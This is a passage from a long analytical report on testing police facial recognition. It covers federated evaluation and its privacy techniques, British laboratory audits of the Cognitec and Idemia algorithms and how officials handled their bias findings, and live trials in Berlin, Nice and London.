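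The other risk came from the 10,000 probes of people who supposedly had no second photograph in the database. A very high score for one of these probes might mean that the police had recorded the same person twice under different names. The BKA had assigned the code numbers, so it could in principle have traced them back to the files and opened an inquiry. There is no sign that it did, but a rule against using test results as leads would protect people better than relying on the BKA's restraint.

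By 2023 INPOL-Z held almost 6.7 million photographs of about 4.6 million people, according to heise online. A police force that wants larger and more varied test sets has less incentive to delete photographs of people it no longer suspects. The law should therefore require the police to delete photographs on the same date whether or not a tester still wants them.

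## Federated evaluation: sending the software to the data

In its 2019 test, the BKA kept its photographs in a locked room and had Fraunhofer's experts come to them. Federated evaluation applies a similar idea to many archives. Each police force runs the same test on its own computers and data, and shares only the results, such as how many searches missed the right person.

Federated evaluation leaves the software unchanged, unlike federated training (usually called federated learning), in which the software learns from each archive and each force sends out the resulting adjustments to the model. Those adjustments can contain traces of the faces they were learned from, and the finished model keeps what it learned.

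In a central sealed test like NIST's, one organisation gathers the data and companies send it their software. *Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2018) proposes this kind of test for medical AI, with a platform that runs each model on secret test data and returns the results. A central tester can look at the pictures when a result seems odd, but somebody first has to copy everyone's data to one place.

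Medicine also has tools for federated evaluation, including MedPerf, which tests medical AI on clinical data at separate sites (*Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net*, 2026). A MedPerf benchmark is a set of containers (software packages that run the same way on any computer) that prepare the data, run the reference models and calculate the scores. An administrator has to approve the benchmark, and the organisations that hold the data run it themselves.

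### Running the test

A police version could work like this:

1. The organiser fixes the software version, the threshold and the test script, and publishes a digital fingerprint of each so that nobody can swap them unnoticed.
2. Each force draws a random sample of its archive, plus probe images of people who are in the sample and people who are not.
3. The script runs the searches and counts the misses and false matches for each demographic group.
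4. The organiser adds up the forces' counts and protects any that are small enough to reveal something about one person.
5. The organiser calculates error rates and confidence intervals.

Every force has to search a database with the same number of faces, because the false positive identification rate (FPIR) normally rises with the size of the database. Otherwise the same software could look ten times worse at a force with 500,000 photographs than at one with 50,000.

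The forces also need to send counts, because percentages alone can't be combined into an accurate overall rate. If one force misses two people in 100 searches and another misses 99 in 9,900, the average of their miss rates is 1.5%, but their combined miss rate is about 1%.

The confidence interval depends on whether the organiser wants the miss rate for the forces tested or for all forces. Suppose five forces make 10,000 searches each and miss 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 7% of people. Pooling the searches gives a miss rate of 3%, with a 95% interval of about 2.85% to 3.15%. That interval is right for those five archives. If the five are a sample of all forces, the 95% interval for the average force is 0.1% to 5.9%, and a sixth force's miss rate could be higher than that.

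Pooling helps most with small groups. The British laboratory would have needed to test 300 Black women to show that Corsight's software met the national guideline, and five forces that each tested 60 could reach that number together. This assumes that no woman appears in two archives, which nobody can check without comparing the archives.

Because the British laboratory recruited volunteers, it could have sent their pictures to the police forces instead of obtaining custody photographs as filler. Each force would have compared them with its own archive and returned the highest score for each volunteer. If the software compares faces one pair at a time, the highest of those scores is also the highest score in a combined database, so the laboratory would have found the same false matches. The forces would have to delete the volunteers' pictures afterwards, and a very high score could still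 reveal that a volunteer had been in custody.

The main weakness of a federated test is that the organiser cannot see the data, and so might count mislabelled pictures, like those the German institute removed, as failures of the software. Records of one person under two names are a bigger problem, because when the software correctly matches them, the script counts a false match. When real false matches are as rare as one in 100 million comparisons, a few such records could outnumber them.

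Somebody at each force therefore has to look at the highest-scoring "false" matches, and will learn which people have two identities. That reviewer probably works for the police, whereas a central test can use someone from a laboratory that is not allowed to pass this information on.

### What the privacy techniques hide

Error counts can reveal information about individuals. Readers could work out from the British laboratory's published rates that one woman had caused five of the seven false alerts, but not who she was. But if a small force published a result for a group with only one member, anyone who recognised that person from the description would learn that the police had their photograph.

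The simplest protection is to withhold small counts, such as those below five. But readers can sometimes work out a withheld count by subtraction. If the total is 20 and the published groups account for 19, the missing count is one. Withholding also makes the organiser's combined total too low. If 20 forces each withheld a count of four errors, that total would omit 80 errors. It is better to combine the counts first and then protect the result.

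*Secure aggregation* lets the organiser add up counts without seeing them. Suppose forces A, B and C have counts of 2, 0 and 5. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one force adds to its count and the other subtracts. If A and B choose 31, A and C choose 12, and B and C choose 44, the forces send:

- A: 2 + 31 + 12 = 45
- B: 0 − 31 + 44 = 13
- C: 5 − 12 − 44 = −51

The random numbers cancel, and the sum is 7. Real systems use much larger random numbers so that the individual messages reveal nothing. B and C could still work out A's count if they cooperated.

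However, secure aggregation would also hide which force missed 7% of people. The public has good reason to want each force's result, and a police force, unlike the people in an archive, doesn't need protection from publication. Secure aggregation therefore suits the counts for small groups better than a force's overall error rate.

Secure hardware is part of a computer chip that runs a program in memory the computer's owner cannot read, and signs a statement of which program it ran. With it, a company could let a force test its software without exposing the model, and the organiser could check that the force used the agreed version. The signed statement cannot prove that the force supplied genuine data.

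Encrypted matching compares two face templates without decrypting them, and only the holder of the key can read the score. Two police forces could use it to search one force's probe images against the other's archive without showing each other the faces. They could also use it to search for suspects, so a test that introduced it might leave them with a joint search system.

| Technique | What it hides | From whom | What it leaves exposed |
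|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Each force's counts | The organiser and other forces | The total |
| Differential privacy | Whether one person's data affected the result | Readers of the result | The original data, to the force that holds them |
| Secure hardware | The data and software while the test runs | The computer's owner | The results, and everything if someone breaks the chip's protection |
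| Encrypted matching | The probe and the archive | The two sides of the search, from each other | The score, to the holder of the key |

None of these techniques hides a photograph from the force that already has it.

### Adding noise to a small count

Differential privacy protects people by adding random noise to a result before anyone publishes it. Its strength depends on a number called epsilon (ε). For every possible result, and for every person in the data, the method has to satisfy:

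P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the person's data)

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. At ε = 1, including someone can raise or lower the probability of a result by a factor of at most about 2.7. A smaller ε gives more protection.

For a count, testers can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away on both sides. The noise has to be large enough to hide the most that one person could contribute:

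standard deviation of the noise = √2 × (largest change one person can cause) ÷ ε

The seven false alerts came from three people. Each person did ten walks, so one person could add up to ten alerts. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14, twice the true count. The published count would be below zero about a quarter of the time.

Testers can reduce the noise by limiting how much each person counts:

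| Published count | True value | Largest change from one person | Standard deviation of the noise | Range containing 95% of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All false alerts | 7 | 10 | 14 | ±30 |
| False alerts, at most two per person | 4 | 2 | 2.8 | ±6 |
| People with any false alert | 3 | 1 | 1.4 | ±3 |

Counting people instead of alerts makes the noise tolerable, but it estimates how many people resemble someone on the watchlist, not how often officers would have a wrong match to deal with. The woman with five false alerts counts once, although five stops are much worse for her than one.

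Even the count of people is too noisy to compare ethnic groups. The three people were two Black recruits and one Asian recruit, and noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 on each group's count could easily reverse that order. Publishing results at several thresholds adds more noise, because the results have to share the total ε. With four thresholds and a total ε of 1, each count gets an ε of 0.25 and noise with a standard deviation of 5.7.

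The noise does not grow with the number of people in the test, so differential privacy works much better for large archives. If 3,000 people in a national test had false matches, an error of one or two would hardly matter. Secure aggregation also helps, because each force can add only a small share of the noise, and the noise in the total then has the original standard deviation of 1.4. If 25 forces each added the full noise to their own counts, the standard deviation would be 7.

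For a few hundred volunteers, it would be more sensible to ask them to consent to exact counts.

### Who has tried it

The published accounts of the main European projects on police data and AI describe no completed federated evaluation, and none of the forces involved appears to have published one. LAGO, an EU-funded project on data for research into crime and terrorism, was developing the necessary software. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, on CORDIS, the EU's website for research results, describes a container-based sandbox that would let users test trained models without disclosing data outside their premises. The sandbox was still under development in the period to April 2025, and the report gives no test results. LAGO was separately developing federated learning to train models on data that researchers could not access.

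The EU also plans a Security Data Space for Innovation, through which police forces would share data for developing and testing AI. Statewatch's *Building the infrastructure* reports that in 2022 the European Commission offered to pay up to half of the expected €8 million cost, and nobody applied. The Commission explained that national governments were interested but could not guarantee the rest of the money or enough involvement from their authorities.

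A smaller call, with a budget of €1 million, led to the TESSERA project, whose members included the Spanish interior ministry and the Greek police. According to the Law and Internet Foundation (2026), one of its partners, TESSERA worked on mapping and standardising datasets and assessing their quality, and ended in June 2026. A federated test would need all of this work, but the foundation does not mention one in its account.

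STARLIGHT, which finished in January 2026, developed or improved more than 70 AI tools for police forces, according to CORDIS's *Transparent, ethical AI tools making sense of massive and heterogeneous data*. An interim account on CORDIS lists 81 datasets and describes plans for police and technical partners to evaluate tools at hackathons and pilot demonstrations. These events can show whether a tool fits investigators' work, but they are a poor substitute for measuring its errors in the same way on each force's data.

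Europol, the EU's police agency, chose a central system. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) describes its research environment, ODIN, which Europol set up in 2023. Staff temporarily copy personal data for a project into an isolated system and may use it only for that project. By the time of the report, Europol had completed one project, a tool for cleaning up noisy recordings, and had three more planned. The Europol Regulation requires it to erase the data afterwards. It also forbids decisions about the people concerned based on the research, a rule the German test lacked.

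Biometrics researchers built a testing platform called BEAT, also with EU money. Users choose data and software modules, and the platform runs the experiment and returns the result, according to *Biometrics Evaluation and Testing (BEAT)* from Idiap, the Swiss research institute that led the project. The platform's terms of service (Idiap, 2014) describe the biometric databases as only "indirectly accessible" to users. BEAT is closer to a sealed test than to a federated one, but it can also attest results. A federated test of police AI would need similar attestation, because otherwise the public would have only each force's word that it ran the agreed test.

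The law is also unsettled. In *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis*, Brannvall, Svensson and colleagues (2025) plan to study a Swedish health platform that sends analysis to wherever the data are. They ask who is legally responsible for the processing and whether the combined statistics are anonymous. Police forces would face the same questions if they ran a script written by an outside organiser.

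### Whether it avoids surveillance

The best argument for federated evaluation is that no photographs leave the police force, so it creates no second national collection for someone to steal or another agency to request. But the test still needs archives that last, include demographic labels and work with the same software.

Repeat tests would give forces a reason to keep photographs they should delete. EU research funding already favours keeping data. CORDIS's *Data repository for security research and innovation*, a funding call for a successor to LAGO, would fund a repository that lasts beyond the project and keeps growing. The call covers research data, not police archives, though, and requires compliance with data protection law.

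Comparing error rates between ethnic groups requires ethnicity labels, which some forces, such as Essex Police, do not routinely record for their watchlists. If a force labelled its whole archive to check for bias, investigators could filter their searches by ethnicity. The force could avoid this by labelling only a random sample, storing the labels separately and deleting them after the test.

The common format is the most serious concern. If every force converts its photographs into templates with the same software, the templates become comparable across forces, which a joint search system would require. The test script can create the templates in temporary memory and delete them when it finishes. Under the EU call, however, file formats should be harmonised to improve cross-border exchange, and applicants should address interoperability "with existing operational systems".

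A permanent network could also be used for surveillance. If an organiser can send a script to every archive and collect the results, someone could replace the script that counts errors with one that searches for a face. The network would then work as a shared police database, even though each archive stayed where it was.

The original funding call for the Security Data Space, which Ideal-ist reproduces, describes a "federated data infrastructure" whose sole purpose is innovation, and excludes data sharing for investigations. But in June 2026 the Commission proposed a new Europol law that includes a separate Police Shared Data Space for joint operational analysis. In EDRi's *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight* (2026), a coalition of campaigners objects that the law would also weaken outside supervision of Europol. Governments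 were still discussing the proposal in October, according to documents listed by the Austrian Parliament.

The two data spaces would have different legal purposes, and nothing indicates that police have used the innovation data space for investigations. But a dataset standardised for one would be easier to use in the other. Statewatch also cites a 2023 Europol document that suggests the agency's research sandbox could become the core of the innovation data space. It also points to a planned pipeline through which successful tools could move into operational use.

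A federated test involves as many people without their consent as a central test on the same archives. It creates no copies of the data outside the police, but the police hold any labels or templates it adds and can use them for policing more easily than if a laboratory held them. Officers do not act on the output as long as a rule stops the people who check false matches from passing on what they find.

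If the forces run a single test with temporary templates, they need to keep only the error counts afterwards. A standing network, by contrast, leaves a connection to every archive, so each force should have to approve every script, release only counts, and disconnect its archive when the test is over.

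## Independent audits of facial recognition accuracy

An audit is a test by someone who neither makes the software nor uses it. Its usefulness depends on who the tester is, what they get access to, and who has to act on the result. A researcher who sends photographs to a public web service can measure its mistakes, but can't see the threshold a police force has chosen. A government laboratory may get the software and a copy of police photographs, while the ministry that pays for the work decides when anyone else can read the results.

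For Britain's audit, an expert with good access tested the software that searches the national police database. But for more than a year, the only people who could act on the findings were the police who used the software and the Home Office, the interior ministry that had bought it.

### From Gender Shades to police software

The best-known outside audit is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each by skin type and sex, and ran them through commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. The services misclassified the sex of darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and of lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. The audit tested how well the services classified sex, not how well they identified people, so it could not show how often police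 software would pick out the wrong suspect. Its lasting contribution was to report errors by skin type and sex together, because an average for all women or all darker-skinned people would have hidden the highest error rate.

In 2019, NIST tested 189 facial recognition algorithms and found that false positives were often ten to 100 times as common in some groups as in others. *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, still cites this finding as a reason to report results for each group separately. In one-to-one comparisons, false positives were generally most common for West African, East African and East Asian people and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter. Missed matches varied less between groups, and some search algorithms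 showed no detectable difference in false positives.

The software has improved a great deal since then, but the gaps have not closed. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) cites the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, as reporting that the best-performing system of March 2025 produced false positives 358 times as often for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. Those two groups are the extremes of a long list, so most gaps are much smaller. Still, a police force can't assume that the most accurate product works equally well for everyone.

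The other change is who orders the audits. Buolamwini and Gebru chose which companies to test and when to publish. In Britain, the Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test software that the Home Office had bought.

### The Cognitec audit

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and police forces search it by face about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the audit. The National Physical Laboratory tested the search software, which comes from the German company Cognitec, on the still photographs from the Equitability Study, with the same filler of about 180,000 custody photographs. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), covers 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

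With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches. This is close to perfect for every group, but it reveals nothing about false positives. The differences appeared when the laboratory applied thresholds:

| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | TPIR, Black men | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, Black women | FPIR, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |
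| 0.75 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 95.3% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0 |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 83.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The figure for Black subjects averages 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. At 0.9 the false positives disappear, but the software misses 17% of Black men and 1% of Asian men. No threshold in the table gives similar error rates for every group while still finding nearly everyone.

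The overall rate hides this because it depends on who is in the test. The laboratory recruited enough Black and Asian people to measure their error rates, so they make up about half of its cohort. Suppose instead that the police searched for 10,000 people who were not in the database, with the same mix of groups as the arrest figures for England and Wales that the laboratory cites:

| Group | Searches | FPIR at 0.8 | False positives |
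|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 6,919 | none seen | 0 |
| White women | 1,331 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Black men | 858 | 0.4% | 3 |
| Asian men | 724 | 5.3% | 38 |
| Black women | 101 | 9.9% | 10 |
| Asian women | 68 | 3.0% | 2 |

The overall FPIR would fall from 2.7% to about 0.55% even though the software had not changed. Black women would account for 1% of searches but 18% of false positives. Someone who saw only the overall rate would have no reason to suspect a problem.

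Ratios can also mislead. News reports said that the software produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women, which is true at a setting of 0.8. But the standard error of the white women's rate is as large as the rate itself, as happens when one person causes all the false positives, so the real ratio could be far from 100. At 0.7 the ratio is only about five, but that setting is much worse for Black women because nearly three-quarters of their non-mated searches return a false match.

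The police have not disclosed which setting they use, but the Home Office says that at that setting the software finds over 99% of people who are in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at settings of about 0.8 or below.

The real database is also about 100 times as large as the test database. Most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image, so the number of stored pictures from that group matters most. If the national database has the same mix as the arrest figures, it contains about six times as many pictures of Black women as the test did, and about 84 times as many of white women. By the formula for database size, FPIR at 0.8 would then be about 50% for Black women and 8% for white women. This estimate is rough, partly because many of the 19 million pictures show the same people, but it suggests that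 the test exaggerated the ratio between the groups and understated how often the police get a false match.

### Who a false match harms

In a retrospective search, a false match harms someone whose custody photograph is in the database and who now appears to be a suspect, rather than the person in the probe image, whom the police have failed to identify. The laboratory therefore also tallied who was wrongly returned as a candidate.

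A threshold reduces false candidates for every group, but not equally. If the police searched for the same mix of people as they arrest, a threshold of 0.7 would cut the number of white men wrongly returned as the top candidate by about 92%, and the number of Black women by about 70%. The laboratory adds that the choice of whom to search for can affect the racial mix of false candidates more than bias in the algorithm does. A police force that mostly investigates Black suspects will mostly get false candidates who are Black, even with unbiased software.

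### The replacement

The Home Office plans to replace Cognitec's software with an algorithm from the French company Idemia in a new national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm on the same photographs for its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). The right person ranked first in all 3,513 searches where the database held another photograph of them. Photographs of other people scored no higher than 3,051 and true matches scored no lower than 3,981, so any threshold between those scores gave no errors for any group.

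A perfect score makes it hard to see what would happen under more difficult conditions, so the laboratory also tried thresholds that were too low or too high. The two products can be compared at settings where their overall FPIR is similar:

| | Cognitec at 0.8 | Idemia at 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| TPIR, everyone | 99.0% | 100% |
| FPIR, everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| FPIR, white people | 0.04% | 1.5% |
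| FPIR, Asian people | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| FPIR, Black people | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| FPIR, Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |

Idemia's errors are spread much more evenly, and the laboratory found no statistically significant differences at this setting. The larger national database would probably not undermine the result by itself. In the laboratory's figures, cutting the FPIR tenfold requires raising the threshold by roughly 480 points. If that trend continues, a database 100 times as large would need a threshold of about 3,300 for an FPIR of 1%, which is still below the lowest true-match score.

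Poor pictures are a bigger risk. The probe photographs were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. With a blurred still from a shop camera, true matches would score closer to strangers, which would give the police a reason to lower the threshold. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive identification rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although with so few people the differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant. The new software is fairer only if the police keep to the right threshold when they want more leads.

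### What happened to the findings

The police had faced this choice with Cognitec's software. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reconstructs the events from documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces. Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women and uneven results across racial groups. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the laboratory had found more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias.

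It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. The council's documents describe a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

It's unclear how much the police lost. On the laboratory's good photographs, even raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would lose only about 7% of true matches, so the three-quarters drop in results means either that most of the missing results were false or that real probe images score far lower than the test ones. The audit can't show which, because it did not include poor images. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found evidence of a positive match in 81 of 4,006 searches, or 2%, across the national database and a separate database of child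 abuse images. If English searches are similar, the great majority of possible matches don't lead to a confirmed identification, and the higher threshold might have kept most of the useful ones. A count of confirmed identifications before and after the change would have shown whether it did. The Scottish review recommended collecting better data on effectiveness, according to Computer Weekly.

Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it for publication that October. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the police inspectorate urged forces to make full use of retrospective searches, also in April 2025, before the public knew about the bias. The Home Office published the audit on 4 December 2025. By then, at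 25,000 searches a month, the police had run about 350,000 searches since restoring the lower threshold.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only the week before, so it could not have challenged the reversal in October 2024. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing that we had not previously been told", despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

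In its response, the Home Office relied on people to catch the errors. A trained operator looks at every possible match, then an investigating officer reviews it and seeks other evidence. The police reissued their training and guidance to remind staff of these steps. But the laboratory had expressly left human review out of its evaluation, so the audit did not test the main safeguard.

The Home Office asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, to investigate it, including whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectorate reported on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the *Guardian*'s coverage, reports that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". In a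 few cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Users also searched with pictures that were blurred or showed several people. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

These findings weaken the Home Office's defence considerably, although they don't show how often the checks fail. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey. CaraComp lists missing search records among the inspectors' findings, which makes the lack of reported wrongful arrests less reassuring. Someone the police questioned because of a false match might also never learn why they were questioned.

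The inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. That share is higher than the 56% recorded before the threshold change, so it is not evidence that the police went back to the stricter setting.

### The privacy cost of an audit

Raji and colleagues argue in *Saving Face* that an audit can harm the people it is meant to protect. To measure errors for a small group, an auditor needs many faces from that group, labelled by race and sex. The people most exposed to surveillance then contribute the most data. In 2019, IBM released a collection of about a million photographs from Flickr, with measurements of the faces, to help make face software fairer, but the people in the pictures had not agreed to this.

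The British audits have the same problem. Black women and white men each make up a sixth of the filler pictures, but in the laboratory's figures Black women account for about 1% of arrests and white men for 69%. If the archive had that national mix, a Black woman's picture would have been almost 70 times as likely as a white man's to be used in the test. The filler came from London, where the mix is different, so the real ratio was probably smaller. But any balanced sample from an unbalanced archive will use a larger share of the minority's pictures than of the majority's.

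Raji and colleagues also worry that companies can tune their software to a published test without improving it elsewhere, and that a better score can make wider use seem acceptable. The Home Office commissioned the Cognitec audit alongside work to increase facial recognition searching significantly, and wanted the results to inform its investments. Idemia's perfect score now supports a new national service, which may also let officers photograph people on the street and search for them on the spot. An accurate system that police use often could intrude on more people than an inaccurate one they rarely use.

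Auditors can reply that the errors fall on the same groups whether or not anyone measures them. Police forces were searching the national database by face for about a decade before the laboratory's findings reached police chiefs. The audit also needed no new labels, since the recruits reported their own ethnicity and the Metropolitan Police already had it for the custody photographs. Raji and colleagues want to limit what passing an audit can justify, not to end auditing.

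This reply is persuasive where someone has to act on a bad result. The test that used Black women's custody photographs as filler showed that these women needed better protection, which they then got for about a month.

On the five questions, the Cognitec and Idemia audits themselves added little surveillance. They required no new photographs, because the laboratory reused ones from 2022, and no officer acted on the output. The identifiable data were copies of custody photographs that the police could already search, along with new templates in each company's format. The error rates and the dataset remain, and each further audit gives the police another reason to keep the dataset. The new national service adds much more to what the police can do. The audits did not create it, but their results made it easier to justify.

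### Auditing without holding images

Measuring error rates requires faces with known identities, but the failures after the Cognitec audit mostly did not concern error rates. An auditor could have found them in records. Without holding a single photograph, an auditor can require a police force to provide:

- the threshold in use, with the date, reason and author of every change
- the number of searches that returned a candidate, that an officer confirmed, and that turned out to be right
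- the same counts by ethnicity, sex and age, wherever the police already record them
- proof that it deleted custody photographs on time

Keeping custody photographs that should have been deleted affects accuracy as well as privacy. Inspectors found that police forces had done this, which exposes people who should not be in the database to false matches.

*A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022), from the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at the University of Cambridge, judged police deployments in England and Wales against known practices for safe and ethical use, including privacy, equality, accountability and oversight. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has since audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The ICO asked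 for clearer records of where images come from and who receives them, and for checks on accuracy and bias. It found better compliance for live facial recognition than for retrospective searches, as Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports. This may be partly because live deployments draw far more public attention.

Records can't replace tests on faces, because they leave out the people the software missed and their accuracy depends on the officers who fill them in. But an auditor can use records continuously, while a laboratory test covers one version of the software on one set of pictures. A sensible arrangement would combine the two, with a sealed laboratory test whenever the software changes and a notice to the auditor whenever the threshold changes.

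The auditor would also need the power to publish without the Home Office's permission and to order a stricter setting. In November 2026, the Home Office announced in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* that it would create an independent watchdog for police technology. If such a body had existed in October 2024 with both powers, the police would have had to persuade it that the lost leads mattered more than the protection against false matches.

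## Trials in public places and their outcomes

Police forces have tested live facial recognition in railway stations, shopping streets and football grounds to learn how many wanted people walk past a camera and whether an officer can find the right person in a crowd after an alert. Laboratory audits cannot measure either. Most of the people scanned in these trials had not agreed to take part.

Yeung and Li compared four of these programmes, which ran in London, South Wales, Berlin and Nice between 2016 and 2020. In Berlin and Nice, the police used volunteers as targets. The police in London and South Wales searched for people they wanted to find, and arrested some of them.

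### Volunteers and wanted people

When the targets are volunteers, testers can log every time one of them passes and so measure the true positive identification rate (TPIR). They can't measure it in a search for wanted people, because the police learn only about those who trigger an alert. If a trial produces ten correct alerts, the system may have found ten of the 11 people on the watchlist who walked past, or ten of 100, and the police cannot tell which. Running the cameras for longer doesn't help, because each extra day adds an unknown number of missed people.

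The count of false alerts is also incomplete, because officers lose some people in the crowd before checking their identity. A trial in a public place is better suited to testing whether officers dismiss bad alerts, reach the right person in time and treat that person lawfully.

Yeung and Li propose a sequence modelled on drug testing: laboratory tests, then volunteers in a controlled field setting, then closely monitored real-world trials, and monitoring after adoption. This order limits harm because police can reject software that misses most volunteers before using it on a crowd with a real watchlist. Late-stage drug trials also compare the new treatment with the existing one, but according to Yeung and Li, nobody had systematically tested whether live facial recognition makes the police better at finding wanted people.

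A force can also put volunteers on the watchlist during a live operation, as the Cambridge researchers did with actors in Chelmsford. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) describes a "Blue Watchlist" of officers and staff who walk past the camera at the start of a deployment, and states that the force can measure its recognition rate only with known subjects. Colleagues who know where the camera is and want the test to go well are probably easier to recognise than someone avoiding arrest, so the test is likely to overstate the recognition rate, though an overstated figure is still far better than none.

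### Berlin and Nice

The German Federal Police and the rail operator Deutsche Bahn tested three companies' products on existing cameras at Berlin's Südkreuz station from August 2017 to July 2018. They recruited 312 volunteers for the first phase and 201 for the second. Each volunteer carried a transmitter, so the testers knew when that person was near a camera and could count both correct alerts and misses. Every volunteer received a €25 gift card, and a few who passed most often won an Apple Watch.

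The interior ministry declared the pilot a success, with 80% accuracy. Yeung and Li cite an analysis that puts the success rate between 12% and 65.8%. Of ten wanted people walking past, the police would expect to find eight at the ministry's rate but about one at the lowest. The ministry had not specified beforehand what would count as efficient, so there was no agreed standard for judging these figures.

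Another limitation of the design was its small watchlist. The list contained only volunteers, so a match on any other passenger was easy to recognise as false. But a list of about 300 faces produces few false matches. If false matches rise in proportion to the size of the list, a watchlist of 18,000 would produce almost 60 times as many.

The transmitters measured the volunteers well, but the cameras also filmed passengers who had not volunteered. Blue stickers marked the test area, and white ones marked a route around it. Critics argued that the passengers whose faces the software processed were research participants too, and that the testers should have asked for their consent. Nobody had told the volunteers that the transmitters also recorded their speed and the temperature, so they had not agreed to that either.

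The trial in Nice was much smaller. For three days in February 2019, the police used six cameras at one entrance to the city's carnival, with software a company supplied for free. Signs announced the test, and visitors could use another entrance. The police staged situations such as finding a lost child or a wanted person.

Only eight volunteers supplied photographs for the watchlist. One wore a disguise and another's photograph was 40 years old. Both are worth testing, but one disguise shows only whether the software can recognise someone in that disguise. Even if the software had recognised all eight, its true miss rate could have been as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. The carnival entrance was also a controlled gate where staff checked bags one at a time, so the results might not hold on an open street. In its report, the city nevertheless called the trial a success and asked for a law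 to support further use.

### London, 2016 to 2019

The Metropolitan Police ran ten trials with real watchlists. The cameras scanned about 18,260 faces. Officers approached 27 people, ten of whom were on the list, and arrested nine. The watchlists ranged from 42 to 2,401 people, and most of the arrests came in the last few trials, after the force had greatly enlarged the lists.

Two researchers from the University of Essex watched the last six trials from the control rooms. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, followed 42 alerts from the screen to the street:

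- Officers dismissed 16 because they did not believe that the two pictures matched.
- They tried to stop the other 26 people and lost four in the crowd.
- Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were not the person on the watchlist and eight were.

An evaluator could correctly report very different accuracy figures from this record. The eight correct matches are 19% of all alerts but 36% of completed stops. If the officers were right to dismiss the 16 alerts, the system produced at least 30 false alerts, or about 0.16% of the 18,260 faces scanned in all ten trials.

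Officers reviewing the alerts caught 16 of the 30 false ones and acted on the other 14. Fussey and Murray observed a presumption to intervene, meaning that officers tended to stop someone after an alert unless they saw a reason not to. This evidence comes from older software and a few dozen alerts, but it suggests that human review is a weak safeguard. A trial whose only targets were volunteers would have revealed this only if officers had responded to the alerts.

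The evaluators also disagreed about what the trials were for. The National Physical Laboratory's 2020 report, which the Metropolitan Police had commissioned, concluded that live facial recognition would help stop dangerous people and make London safer, and compared the trials favourably with manhunts. Yeung and Li call the conclusion "methodologically indefensible", partly because a manhunt pursues one very dangerous suspect, while many of the people found in the trials had no link to serious crime. Fussey and Murray found no clear research plan for testing whether the technology was useful to the police.

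In one deployment, the police put cameras near the Westfield shopping centre in Stratford, although local intelligence indicated that offences were concentrated some distance away. Senior officers attributed much of the crime that concerned them to homeless people, few of whom went to the shopping centre. Nothing the cameras recorded there could show that they reduced that crime.

Arrest counts were also unreliable because some people triggered an alert for a serious offence that the courts had already dealt with, and officers then arrested them for something more minor. Fussey and Murray thought it unlikely that the minor offence would have put these people on the watchlist.

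### South Wales and the *Bridges* judgment

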